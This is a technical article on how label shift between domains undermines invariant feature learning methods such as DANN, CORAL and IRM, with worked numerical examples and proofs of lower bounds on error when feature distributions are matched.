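# Label shift as an obstacle to learning invariant features

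## What label shift is and what invariant feature learning assumes

Label shift is a change in class proportions between datasets. For example, a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" encounters label shift every winter, when a larger share of patients have pneumonia. Invariant feature learning is a family of methods for training classifiers to work in a setting that supplied no labelled training data, such as a new hospital. These methods compare several training datasets and favour features that behave alike in all of them, in the hope that the features will behave the same way in the new setting. However, "behave alike" can mean at least three things, and two of the three can conflict with a change in class proportions.

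### Domains, generalisation and adaptation

A domain is one joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, such as the distribution of data from one hospital, one user or one period of time. Researchers partly choose where one domain ends and the next begins. The benchmark *Wild-Time* (2022) divides a span of years into windows and treats each window as a domain. One of its tasks is to predict the subject category of an arXiv preprint from its title.

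*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes two settings. In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled data from several domains and must predict in a new domain from which it has no data. In domain adaptation, which is easier, the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test domain. For example, a month of X-rays from a new hospital, even without diagnoses, can help the learner estimate how common pneumonia is there, but in domain generalisation it wouldn't have those X-rays. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without test data, a method has to assume that some statistical regularity of the training domains also holds in the test domain, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

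Most of the methods discussed here look for that regularity in a representation, meaning the features Z = g(X) that a neural network computes from the input X. A final classifier h then predicts the label from Z.

### What can change between domains

A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, describes a motor insurer that predicts claim sizes from vehicle type, policyholder age and region. If the mix of customers changes next year but customers of a given kind keep making the same claims, the shift is covariate. Tasche adds that the insurer could instead assume that claim sizes change while the mix of vehicles, ages and regions behind a claim of a given size stays the same. Without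 next year's claims, the insurer has little besides its knowledge of the business to decide between the two assumptions.

That reverse assumption is label shift, also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". The label proportions, P(Y), change and, in the strict sense of the term, P(X|Y) stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but it is more common, so an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to show it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, when a person with the symptoms is more likely to have the disease, although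 the disease produces the same symptoms as before. P(Y|X) therefore changes, and a covariate-shift model of the outbreak would be wrong. Strict label shift is most plausible where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Prevalence can differ greatly between sites. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the test data from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a third collection, iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older, which shows why pure label shift is rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) attributes changes in prevalence to seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice, and at least the last two can also change what a typical case looks like.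 *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that what varies between sites is the prevalence of a disease's causes. If two causes leave different traces in a patient's record, a change in their mix changes P(X|Y) along with P(Y).

Label shift also occurs outside medicine, for example in scientific publishing. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) uses 233,748 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 1991 and 2020, each labeled with one of 23 subject categories. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* that the category proportions change with research trends. The strict assumption can hold only approximately here too, because the classifier works from the words of each abstract, and researchers in a given field wrote about somewhat different things in 2020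 than in 1991.

The shift is conditional when P(X|Y) changes, so that a class looks different in different domains. In *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the example of street scenes at night, when street lamps shine but pedestrians are hard to see, so the same change of domain affects the two classes in opposite ways. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term "manifestation shift" for cases where a disease affects the anatomy differently across domains, and warns that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about the form of the difference.

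In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) relax the label shift assumption. Their condition, generalised label shift, requires only that some representation Z = g(X) has the same P(Z|Y) in both domains, while P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) may change too. Their example is handwritten digits from two collections, MNIST and USPS. The images differ, but the contour of a given digit may look roughly alike in both. They regard strict label shift as untenable in most applications because the inputs themselves can differ between domains. For example, synthetic training images and real test images do not overlap at all. The relaxed condition is very weak on its own, because a representation that maps every input to the same constant satisfies it. It is appealing because a representation that identifies every label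 correctly also satisfies it, whatever the label proportions.

### Correcting a classifier for new label proportions

Under strict label shift, anyone who knows the new label proportions can correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it. Write P for the training domain and Q for the test domain. Bayes' rule in the test domain gives

Q(y|x) = Q(x|y) Q(y) / Q(x).

Label shift means that Q(x|y) = P(x|y), and Bayes' rule in the training domain gives P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y). Substituting,

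Q(y|x) = P(y|x) · [Q(y) / P(y)] · [P(x) / Q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only rescales the result. Writing w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) for the label weight of class y,

Q(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. The new posterior is proportional to the old posterior times the label weight. Two conditions apply. Every class that occurs in the test domain must occur in training, as Lipton and colleagues require, or its weight would have a zero in the denominator. The classifier's old probabilities must also be accurate, since the formula carries their errors over. The derivation goes through unchanged with Z in place of X, so generalised label shift is enough for a classifier that uses only Z.

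The correction can be large. Suppose the true prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% in August to 5% in January. The label weight is then 50 for pneumonia and about 0.95 for its absence. If the August model correctly gave a patient a 2% probability of pneumonia, an identical patient in January has a probability of about 52%.

A smaller example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Let Z be a binary feature, for instance a sign that a radiologist either sees or does not. It is present in 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones: P(Z=1|Y=1) = 0.8 and P(Z=1|Y=0) = 0.2. In a domain where half the cases are positive,

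P(Y=1|Z=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The best rule there is to predict "positive" exactly when Z=1, and it errs 20% of the time. Now let positives fall to 10%. The label weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for positives and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for negatives, and the corrected posterior is

(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 1.8 × 0.20) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31.

Even a case with the sign is now more likely negative than positive. The old rule still errs 20% of the time, because it misjudges one case in five in each class, regardless of the class mix. The best rule now predicts "negative" for everyone and errs only 10% of the time. In terms of the old probabilities, the threshold for predicting "positive" has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so a case with the sign, at 0.80, falls short.

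A rule that never finds a positive case is useless for screening, and it is best only if a missed positive and a false alarm are equally bad. The feature is still informative, since a case with the sign is about eleven times as likely to be positive as a case without it (0.31 against 0.03). A screening service that gives missed positives more weight than false alarms would choose a different threshold, and would need the corrected probabilities to choose it well.

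### Two methods that require no invariance

The baseline for every comparison is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of pooling the data from all training domains and minimising the average loss. On an equal pool of the 50% and 10% domains, ERM keeps the rule "positive when Z=1" because 63% of the pooled cases with Z=1 are positive.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average by the worst case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups in advance and minimise the largest of the groups' average losses:

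minimise over θ: max over groups k of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] in group k,

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. Their groups combine a label with a misleading attribute. In one data set the smallest group is waterbirds photographed against land, with 56 of 4,795 training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use whole domains as the groups instead.

How well GroupDRO protects against label shift depends on how the groups are chosen. Sagawa and colleagues show that minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimising the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups. With the 50% and 10% domains as groups and strict label shift between them, the mixtures cover every share of positives from 10% to 50%, but only those. They would cover every possible share if the groups were the two classes instead.

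### Three invariances and the methods that pursue them

Invariant feature learning adds a requirement on Z. The table lists the three usual requirements, each applied to the running example, where the training data includes both the 50% domain and the 10% domain.

| Invariance | What must be equal in every domain | Sign Z at 50% and at 10% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How often each value of Z occurs overall | Present in 50% and 26% of cases: violated |
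| Label-conditional | How often each value of Z occurs within each class | Present in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives both times: satisfied |
| Predictive | The probability of each label, given Z | 0.80 and 0.31 for cases with the sign: violated |

Marginal invariance, an equal P(Z), is the classical aim, and *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) still introduces the field with it before turning to work that relies on a stable P(Z|Y). The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It trains a second classifier c to guess from Z which domain an input came from, and trains the features to defeat it:

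minimise over g and h, maximise over c: (label loss of h on Z) − λ (domain loss of c on Z),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and c flips the sign of the training signal, so that every update which would help c tell the domains apart moves the features the other way.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, has the same aim but compares only summary statistics. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add to the label loss a multiple of

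‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

the squared distance between the covariance matrices of the d features in two domains. They note that a network could bring this term to zero by collapsing all inputs to a single point, which is why the label loss has to stay in the objective. Both methods began in domain adaptation, with the unlabelled test domain as one side of the match. For domain generalisation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz match the training domains with one another, and their version of CORAL compares means as well as covariances.

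Ganin and colleagues justified matching P(Z) with a theorem of Ben-David and co-workers. The theorem bounds the error in the test domain by the sum of the training error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, some terms that shrink with more data, and a remainder. The remainder is at least the lowest error, summed over the two domains, that any single classifier can reach. Matching features lowers the second quantity but does not control the remainder, which can grow as the features change and which nobody can measure without test labels.

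Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind this strategy. By Bayes' rule, P(Z|Y) = P(Y|Z) P(Z) / P(Y). If P(Y|Z) and P(Y) are the same in every domain, then matching P(Z) also matches each class with its counterpart, as intended. If P(Y) differs, matching P(Z) no longer guarantees this. In the running example, a domain classifier that predicts "50% domain" when it finds the sign and "10% domain" otherwise is right 62% of the time on equal numbers of cases from each domain, so DANN penalizes the sign. The network can reduce the penalty by blurring the feature or by making more of the negatives in the 10% domain look positive. Better features would worsen the conflict, since a perfect sign would let the domain classifier be right 70% of the time. Theorems on matched feature distributions make this conflict precise.

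Label-conditional invariance, an equal P(Z|Y), avoids the conflict by comparing like with like. Class-conditional DANN, one of the algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test, matches the features of positives with positives and of negatives with negatives. Wu and colleagues write the general form as

minimise the average error over the training domains, subject to equal P(Z|Y=y) in all of them for every class y,

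and in practice replace the constraint by a penalty, summed over classes and pairs of domains. The sign in the running example passes this test with no penalty at all. The price is that the method needs labels in every domain it matches. It can enforce the condition among the training domains but can only hope for it in the test domain, and Wu and colleagues add that features which survive the comparison across many domains may leave out much that would have been useful in the new one.

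Predictive invariance, an equal P(Y|Z), is the aim of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, motivate with pictures of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one domain stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, and a learner should discard it in favour of the animal's shape. Their objective is

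minimise the sum of the training domains' losses for h on Z, subject to h being a best possible classifier on Z in every one of those domains.

The practical version, IRMv1, penalises the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to a fixed multiplier on the model's output. This gradient is zero when rescaling the output could not improve the fit. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint is equivalent to the expected label given the features being the same in every domain. They reject matching the feature distribution P(Z) because the distribution of a causal feature can differ between domains.

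Arjovsky and colleagues' own criterion, IRM, also has trouble with label shift. In the running example, the best classifier on Z follows the sign in one domain and always predicts "negative" in the other, so IRM's constraint rules the sign out. It also rules out a constant representation, whose best prediction is the share of positives, 0.5 in one domain and 0.1 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues count the empty set of features as invariant, but in an example where the average of Y never changes. For IRM, unlike DANN, the conflict shrinks as features predict the label better. A feature that fully determines the label gives probabilities of 0 and 1 in every domain, and these stay the same when the label proportions change.

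Under label shift, no representation Z can have both marginal and predictive invariance. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|Z) over the distribution of Z, so P(Y) can change only if P(Z) or P(Y|Z) changes.

### Two problems, damaged features and a wrong threshold

Label shift can do harm at two separate points, and the remedies differ.

Label shift among the training domains can damage the features themselves. Suppose a model is trained on the breast masses from Emory and iCAD together. About a quarter of the Emory cases and nearly all of the iCAD cases are malignant, so any trace of the source, such as a scanner's typical contrast, strongly predicts the label, and ERM would likely learn to use it. An invariance penalty is meant to suppress such traces. But real signs of malignancy are also far more common in the iCAD images, so a penalty on differences in P(Z) suppresses them too. If training removes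 these signs from the features, adjusting the classifier's output later cannot recover them.

Label shift between training and test can leave a model with good features but the wrong decision threshold. In the running example, this happens when the model is trained in the 50% domain and used in the 10% domain. ERM has this problem as much as any invariant method. The label weights correct it if the new proportions are known or can be estimated from unlabelled test data. Domain generalisation provides no such data, so the threshold remains a guess unless the proportions come from another source, such as public health statistics. In domain adaptation, one change in proportions can harm both the features and the threshold, because methods such as DANN match the training features to those of the test domain.

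*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) makes a related distinction in its error bound between "prior mismatch" and "feature mismatch", and concludes that either can degrade performance without the other. In that bound, the effect of changed class proportions depends on the error rates of the individual classes. The two classes in the running example have equal error rates, so accuracy is 80% both before and after the shift. A benchmark table of accuracies would therefore not reveal the problem, even though a corrected threshold would have halved the error.

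## Proofs that matching feature distributions forces errors

If two domains have different label proportions, and a representation Z has the same distribution in both, then every classifier on Z makes errors in at least one of them. This result holds for any network, any amount of data and any method of matching the features.

### The argument for two classes

Let p and q be the shares of positives in two domains, and let P(Z) be the same in both. A classifier that receives only Z then predicts "positive" for the same share r of cases in each domain.

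In the domain with share p, the difference r − p equals the share of false alarms minus the share of missed positives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |r − p|. In the other domain it is at least |r − q|. Adding them gives

joint error ≥ |r − p| + |r − q| ≥ |p − q|.

With 50% and 10% positives the joint error is at least 0.4, an average of 20% per domain.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this as a theorem about fairness, with groups of people in place of domains. The theorem covers classifiers that satisfy "demographic parity", which means they predict the positive outcome equally often for each group. It follows that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, which would be 20% here.

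The argument extends to more than two classes. For any set of classes, the share of cases whose true label is in the set differs from the share whose predicted label is in it by at most the error rate. The joint error is therefore at least the total variation distance between the two label distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of classes. For two classes, this distance is |p − q|.

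A network can reach the bound if it can recognise both the label and the domain of an input. Suppose it assigns Z = 1 to exactly the positives in the 50% domain, and to all the positives and four ninths of the negatives in the 10% domain. Half the inputs in each domain then have Z = 1, and the rule "positive when Z = 1" makes no errors in the 50% domain but misclassifies 40% of inputs in the 10% domain.

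How much matching raises the joint error depends on how good the features would have been without it. A feature that identifies every label has a joint error of 0, so matching raises the error by at least 0.4. The radiologist's sign from the running example already has a joint error of 0.4, so the bound alone does not show that matching would do harm. Matching would still raise the error, because the sign occurs in 50% of cases in one domain and 26% in the other, and a feature computed from it can have the same distribution in both domains only by ignoring the sign. The best classifier on such a feature always predicts "negative", which gives a joint error of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

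On real data, too, a network's joint error can exceed the bound without any penalty. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The true rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the joint error must be at least 0.197. A network with no penalty already had a joint error of 0.275. With the strongest adversarial penalty, the joint error rose to 0.360 and the gap between the predicted rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028. Zhao and Gordon count these results as confirming their theory. The results are consistent with it, but the theorem did not require the error to rise. Much of the increase came from raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 50, which increased the joint error from 0.295 to 0.360 but narrowed the gap only from 0.032 to 0.028. Such a heavy penalty probably disrupted training in ways that have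 little to do with base rates.

### A bound for imperfectly matched features

Training rarely makes two feature distributions identical. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound on error that allows for a remaining difference, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions a value is drawn from, the divergence is the average number of bits of information the value gives about the flip. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, written d below, obeys the triangle inequality.

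Write P and Q for the two domains and ε_P and ε_Q for the classifier's error rates in them. The theorem has one condition, that the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do: d(P(Y), Q(Y)) ≥ d(P(Z), Q(Z)). Then

ε_P + ε_Q ≥ ½ [d(P(Y), Q(Y)) − d(P(Z), Q(Z))]².

The proof has four steps.

1. The predictions Ŷ = h(Z) depend on Z alone, so they cannot reveal more about the coin than Z does. This is the data processing inequality, and it gives d(P(Ŷ), Q(Ŷ)) ≤ d(P(Z), Q(Z)).
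2. By the triangle inequality, d(P(Y), Q(Y)) ≤ d(P(Y), P(Ŷ)) + d(P(Ŷ), Q(Ŷ)) + d(Q(Ŷ), Q(Y)). The path runs from the true labels in one domain to the predictions there, across to the predictions in the other domain, and from those to its true labels.
3. Within one domain, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between true and predicted labels is at most their total variation distance, which is at most the error rate. The outer two terms in step 2 are therefore at most √ε_P and √ε_Q.
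4. Putting these together, d(P(Y), Q(Y)) − d(P(Z), Q(Z)) ≤ √ε_P + √ε_Q ≤ √(2(ε_P + ε_Q)). Squaring both sides gives the theorem. Squaring is safe only if the left side is not negative, which is why the theorem needs its condition.

For label proportions of 50% and 10%, the divergence is 0.147 bits and d is 0.383. With perfectly matched features, the bound is ½ × 0.147, or about 0.073, which is less than a fifth of the 0.4 from the two-class argument. Most of this gap comes from step 3, which replaces a total variation distance (0.4 for these label distributions) with a Jensen-Shannon divergence that can be much smaller (0.147 here).

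The theorem also applies when the feature distributions don't match exactly. Using total variation throughout extends the two-class argument to this case too, and Zhao and Gordon give both versions. In the total variation version, the joint error is at least the total variation distance between the label distributions minus that between the feature distributions. Between the domains, the label distributions differ by 0.4 and the distributions of the sign by 0.24, so this bound is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, compared with about 0.015 from the Jensen-Shannon version. The true joint error is 0.4.

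Total variation does not always give the stronger bound. For example, if one domain has no positives and another has 10%, and a binary feature is present in 45% of cases in the first and 55% in the second, the total variation distance is 0.1 for both the labels and the feature. The bound is the difference between these distances, so it is zero. The Jensen-Shannon bound is still about 0.01, because Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to differences near 0% than near 50%.

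The total variation bound can be related to the accuracy of DANN's domain classifier. On equal numbers of cases from each domain, the best possible domain classifier is right with probability ½(1 + t), where t is the total variation distance between the feature distributions. At 62% accuracy, t is 0.24. At 70%, t is 0.4, the bound drops to zero, and a perfect feature becomes possible. But a trained domain classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so low accuracy does not prove that the features match. It is safer to count the label classifier's positive predictions in each domain, which requires no labels. Zhao and Gordon show that the joint error is at least the gap between the domains' actual positive rates minus the gap between their predicted positive rates.

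Zhao and colleagues point out that using separate feature networks for the two domains does not help, because the proof depends only on the distributions of Z, not on how they were produced. They also conclude that under a large label shift, minimising the feature distance and the training error "will only increase the target error", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A rising lower bound forces the error up only once the bound reaches the error, and in the census example the error was above the bound from the start.

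### Two counterexamples with equal label proportions

The same paper contains a one-dimensional example that is easy to mistake for an effect of label shift. In one domain, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. In the other, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain.

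Adding 1 to every input in the first domain and subtracting 1 from every input in the second makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so P(Z) matches exactly. But the positives now occupy the upper half of the interval in the first domain and the lower half in the second. Any label a classifier gives a point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so every classifier has a joint error of 1.

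Half the cases in each domain are positive, so there is no label shift, and Zhao and colleagues note that their lower bound is 0. The example shows conditional shift, because the chosen map gives the positives of one domain the same features as the negatives of the other. Mapping the second domain with 2 − x instead of x − 1 avoids the problem. Its positives then also land in the upper half, P(Z) still matches, and a classifier can be perfect in both domains. When the label proportions differ, no map can both match P(Z) and allow a perfect classifier in both domains.

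*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a similar example on a square centred on zero, where a point is positive if its vertical coordinate is above zero. The training data fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and the test data fill the other two. Here too, half the cases in each domain are positive. The network is allowed to keep only one coordinate. Either coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and allows a perfect classifier on the training data. The classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is also perfect on the test data, but the one that uses the horizontal coordinate is wrong on every test case. A learner with only labelled training data and unlabelled test data cannot tell which coordinate to keep.

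Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that, for log loss and the classifier on Z that is best in training, the test loss equals the training loss plus a term for the change in P(Y|Z) and a term for the change in P(Z). DANN tries to reduce the P(Z) term. In both counterexamples that term is zero, so all of the extra loss comes from the change in P(Y|Z).

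Label shift makes some of that loss unavoidable. When P(Z) is the same in both domains, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their versions of P(Y|Z) is at least the divergence between their label distributions. If training has 50% positives and the test domain has 10%, the test loss is at least 0.53 bits per case, however informative the inputs are. Predicting a 10% probability of a positive for every case, without using the inputs, would give a lower loss of 0.47 bits.

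### Several training domains

*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) studies domain generalisation, where the features have to match across several labelled training domains. One of its data sets comes from wearable sensors, with activities as labels and users as domains. Some users avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the first participants could not perform activities that were added later, so knowing that the label is "jogging" gives some information about who wore the sensor.

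Let D be the domain from which a training case comes. The entropy H(D) is the uncertainty about D in bits, and H(D|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. (Akuzawa and colleagues write d for the domain and h for the features.) With an ideal domain classifier and an ideal label classifier, adversarial training amounts to choosing features that

minimise H(Y|Z) − γ H(D|Z),

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Perfect invariance means H(D|Z) = H(D), so that the features reveal nothing about the domain. Best accuracy, which they define through log loss, means H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X), so that the features keep everything the input reveals about the label. The quantity H(Y|X) is the label noise.

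Their central theorem is that no features achieve both if the mutual information of domain and label, I(D;Y) = H(D) − H(D|Y), exceeds the label noise H(Y|X). For the proof, note that being uncertain about D and Y together is at least as bad as being uncertain about D alone:

H(D|Z) ≤ H(D,Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(D|Z,Y) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(D|Y).

The last step holds because knowing Z as well as Y cannot increase the uncertainty about D. If features had both properties, the left side would equal H(D) and H(Y|Z) would equal H(Y|X), so H(D) − H(D|Y) ≤ H(Y|X), which contradicts the assumption. Without label noise, any dependence between domain and label creates a conflict.

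For an equal pool of the 50% and 10% domains, I(D;Y) is 0.147 bits, equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence above because D then serves as the fair coin. The theorem applies only when H(Y|X) is below this value, a condition that is sufficient for a conflict but not necessary. If about 2% of otherwise predictable labels were flipped at random, H(Y|X) would reach 0.147 bits and the theorem would no longer apply. The conflict would remain, since the joint error would be only about 0.04 without matching, while the two-class argument shows it would be at least 0.4 with matching. The theorem also doesn't apply to the sign, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the label, although matching destroys the sign completely.

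A further theorem limits how much invariance is harmless. If there is no label noise and the features keep all the information about the label, so that H(Y|Z) = 0, the chain of inequalities gives H(D|Z) ≤ H(D|Y). Akuzawa and colleagues prove only this upper bound, but features can reach it. Without label noise the input determines the label, so a network could output Z = Y, which gives H(D|Z) = H(D|Y). In the two-domain pool, H(D) is 1 bit and H(D|Y), the harmless maximum, is 0.853 bits. DANN's penalty pushes H(D|Z) toward the full bit, while the method that Akuzawa and colleagues base on this theorem aims for H(D|Y).

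If Z determines Y, then H(D|Z) = H(D|Z,Y). This reaches its maximum, H(D|Y), only when Z contains no information about the domain beyond what the label provides, a condition called label-conditional invariance. Without label noise, then, a network that keeps its accuracy is most invariant when P(Z|Y) is the same in every domain.

### Marginal and label-conditional invariance exclude each other

A network could try to have an equal P(Z) and an equal P(Z|Y) at once, and some methods penalise differences in both. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that under label shift this is impossible if the distributions P(Z|Y=y) of the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. If P(Z|Y) is the same in both domains, then

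P(Z) − Q(Z) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] P(Z|Y=y),

summed over the classes. Label shift makes at least one of the weights in square brackets nonzero, so by linear independence the sum cannot vanish, and P(Z) differs from Q(Z).

With two classes, linear independence means only that the classes have different feature distributions, so any useful feature satisfies it. Luo and Ren defend the condition in general by arguing that features would lose information about the labels without it. With three or more classes, this loss can be partial. Suppose a feature is always "a" for class 1, always "b" for class 2, and either one with equal probability for class 3. If the class proportions change from 30%, 30% and 40% to 40%, 40% and 20%, "a" occurs in half the cases before and after the change. Both invariances hold, and the feature still separates class 1 from class 2 perfectly.

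Luo and Ren also prove that under label shift no representation can make the joint distribution of Z and Y equal in two domains. This is true almost by definition, since the joint distribution includes P(Y), which no function of X can alter. Their remedy is to reweight the training classes by the label weights, in addition to making P(Z|Y) equal. Their upper bound shows that this is sufficient in a particular sense. For a loss between 0 and M, the reweighted training loss and the test loss differ by at most

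2M × (remaining difference in P(Y) + average remaining difference in P(Z|Y)),

with both differences in total variation. If both are zero, the losses are equal. They need not be small: a constant feature also makes them equal.

The theorem behind the claim that correction is necessary does not show that the right label weights are necessary, because it holds for any choice of weights. It gives a lower bound on how much P(Y|Z) differs between the two domains after reweighting, in terms of how much information Z carries about the domain once the label is known. P(Y|Z) can therefore match across domains only if P(Z|Y) does, which is a condition on the features. The theorem also assumes that the reweighted labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. Luo and Ren support this assumption with a lemma that starts from an equal P(Z|Y), which is the property they want to prove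 necessary.

A classifier can also have low error without reweighting. Luo and Ren themselves prove that if P(Z|Y) is equal in both domains and the classes do not overlap in Z, some classifier makes no errors in either domain. Even an equal P(Z|Y) is sometimes unnecessary. In the one-dimensional example, the interval rule makes no errors on the original, unshifted inputs, although the two domains share no inputs. Under label shift, reweighting is necessary for every classifier, whatever its pattern of errors, to have the same average loss in training and test, because this requires the joint distributions to be equal.

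Their algorithm, KECA, alternates between estimating the label weights by the method of Lipton and colleagues and matching P(Z|Y) with a kernel-based distance. It uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing test labels. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, they kept only 30% of the training images for about half the classes. Matching P(Z|Y) gave an average accuracy of 64.9%, and adding the label weights raised it to 65.9%.

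Luo and Ren also trained on synthetic images, tested on real ones, and varied the share of training images they kept for half the classes from 10% to 90%. On average, matching P(Z) gave 57.4%, matching P(Z|Y) 69.9%, and matching P(Z|Y) with label weights 71.4%. This ranking fits the theory, but the disadvantage of matching P(Z) was 10.1 points under the strongest label shift and 12.8 under the weakest. It should shrink as the label proportions come closer together if label shift is the main reason for it. The gain from the label weights was also no larger under the strongest shift (1.1 points) than under the weakest (1.4). Much of the disadvantage probably comes from matching the wrong classes, which can happen even when the proportions are equal.

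### Matching less than the whole distribution

The proofs show that requiring P(Z) to be equal in both domains forces errors, but a method can require less. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) replaces equality with an upper limit on how many times as common any value of Z may be in the test domain as in training. A perfect feature is possible only if this limit is at least the largest label weight. If 50% of training cases and 10% of test cases are positive, the largest weight is that of the negatives, 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the domains are swapped, it is that of the positives, 0.5/0.1 = 5. A suitable limit allows a perfect classifier but does not guarantee one. With a limit of 1.8, the network can classify as few as 10% of the test cases as positive, but these may not be the cases that are actually positive.

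Johansson and colleagues go further and argue that the important condition is support, meaning that the training data cover the regions of Z where test cases occur. Their upper bound on the test error has three parts. The first is the training error, reweighted where training data are dense enough. The second is a penalty for regions where training data are sparse and test data are more common. The third is how much more information the features lose about test labels than about training labels.

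This last term arises because Z can merge different inputs. P(Y|Z=z) is an average over all the inputs that a network maps to z, so it can differ between domains with different mixes of those inputs, even if P(Y|X) never changes. The term is zero if the features are invertible, meaning X can be recovered from Z, but invertible features cannot make poorly overlapping domains overlap more. Measuring the term requires test labels. The whole bound assumes a fixed P(Y|X), which is compatible with strict label shift when the classes do not overlap, as with legible digits.

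When some classes are missing from the test domain, the training data still cover all of it, and matching the feature distributions has no benefit. Johansson and colleagues trained DANN on all ten MNIST digits, using unlabelled test images from which they removed one digit after another. The test error rose steadily as they removed more digits. They then froze the features and fitted a new classifier on labelled test data, and it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on such labels. The features still separated the remaining digits, although less cleanly than without label shift. The failure was mostly in the shared classifier, which treated test features as if they were training features. The theorems allow this because they bound the error of a single classifier used in both domains. A separate classifier for the test domain could do better, but fitting one requires test labels.

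Matching worked better when the test digits had coloured photographs as backgrounds, which made the domains look different. In that setting, DANN improved on ordinary training when the label shift was small, but not when it was large.

### Where the errors occur

A bound on the joint error does not determine how the errors are split between the two domains. If 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 10% in the other, and the feature distributions match, the two error rates can be 0% and 40%, 40% and 0%, or 20% each.

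In domain adaptation, only the training domain has labels, so training tends to reduce the error there and leave the rest of the minimum combined error of 0.4 on the test domain. *Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proves that under label shift, zero training error and exactly matched feature distributions force a positive test error. By the two-class argument, that error is at least 40% here.

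Zhao and Gordon prove that two groups' error rates differ by at most the sum of the label noise in both groups, the distance between their input distributions, and the disagreement between their best classifiers. When the features are matched, the distance is zero, but the noise and disagreement together are at least as large as the gap in label proportions. Under label shift, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee a difference in error rates smaller than that gap. In their census experiment, the difference fell only from 0.115 without a penalty to 0.112 with the strongest one.

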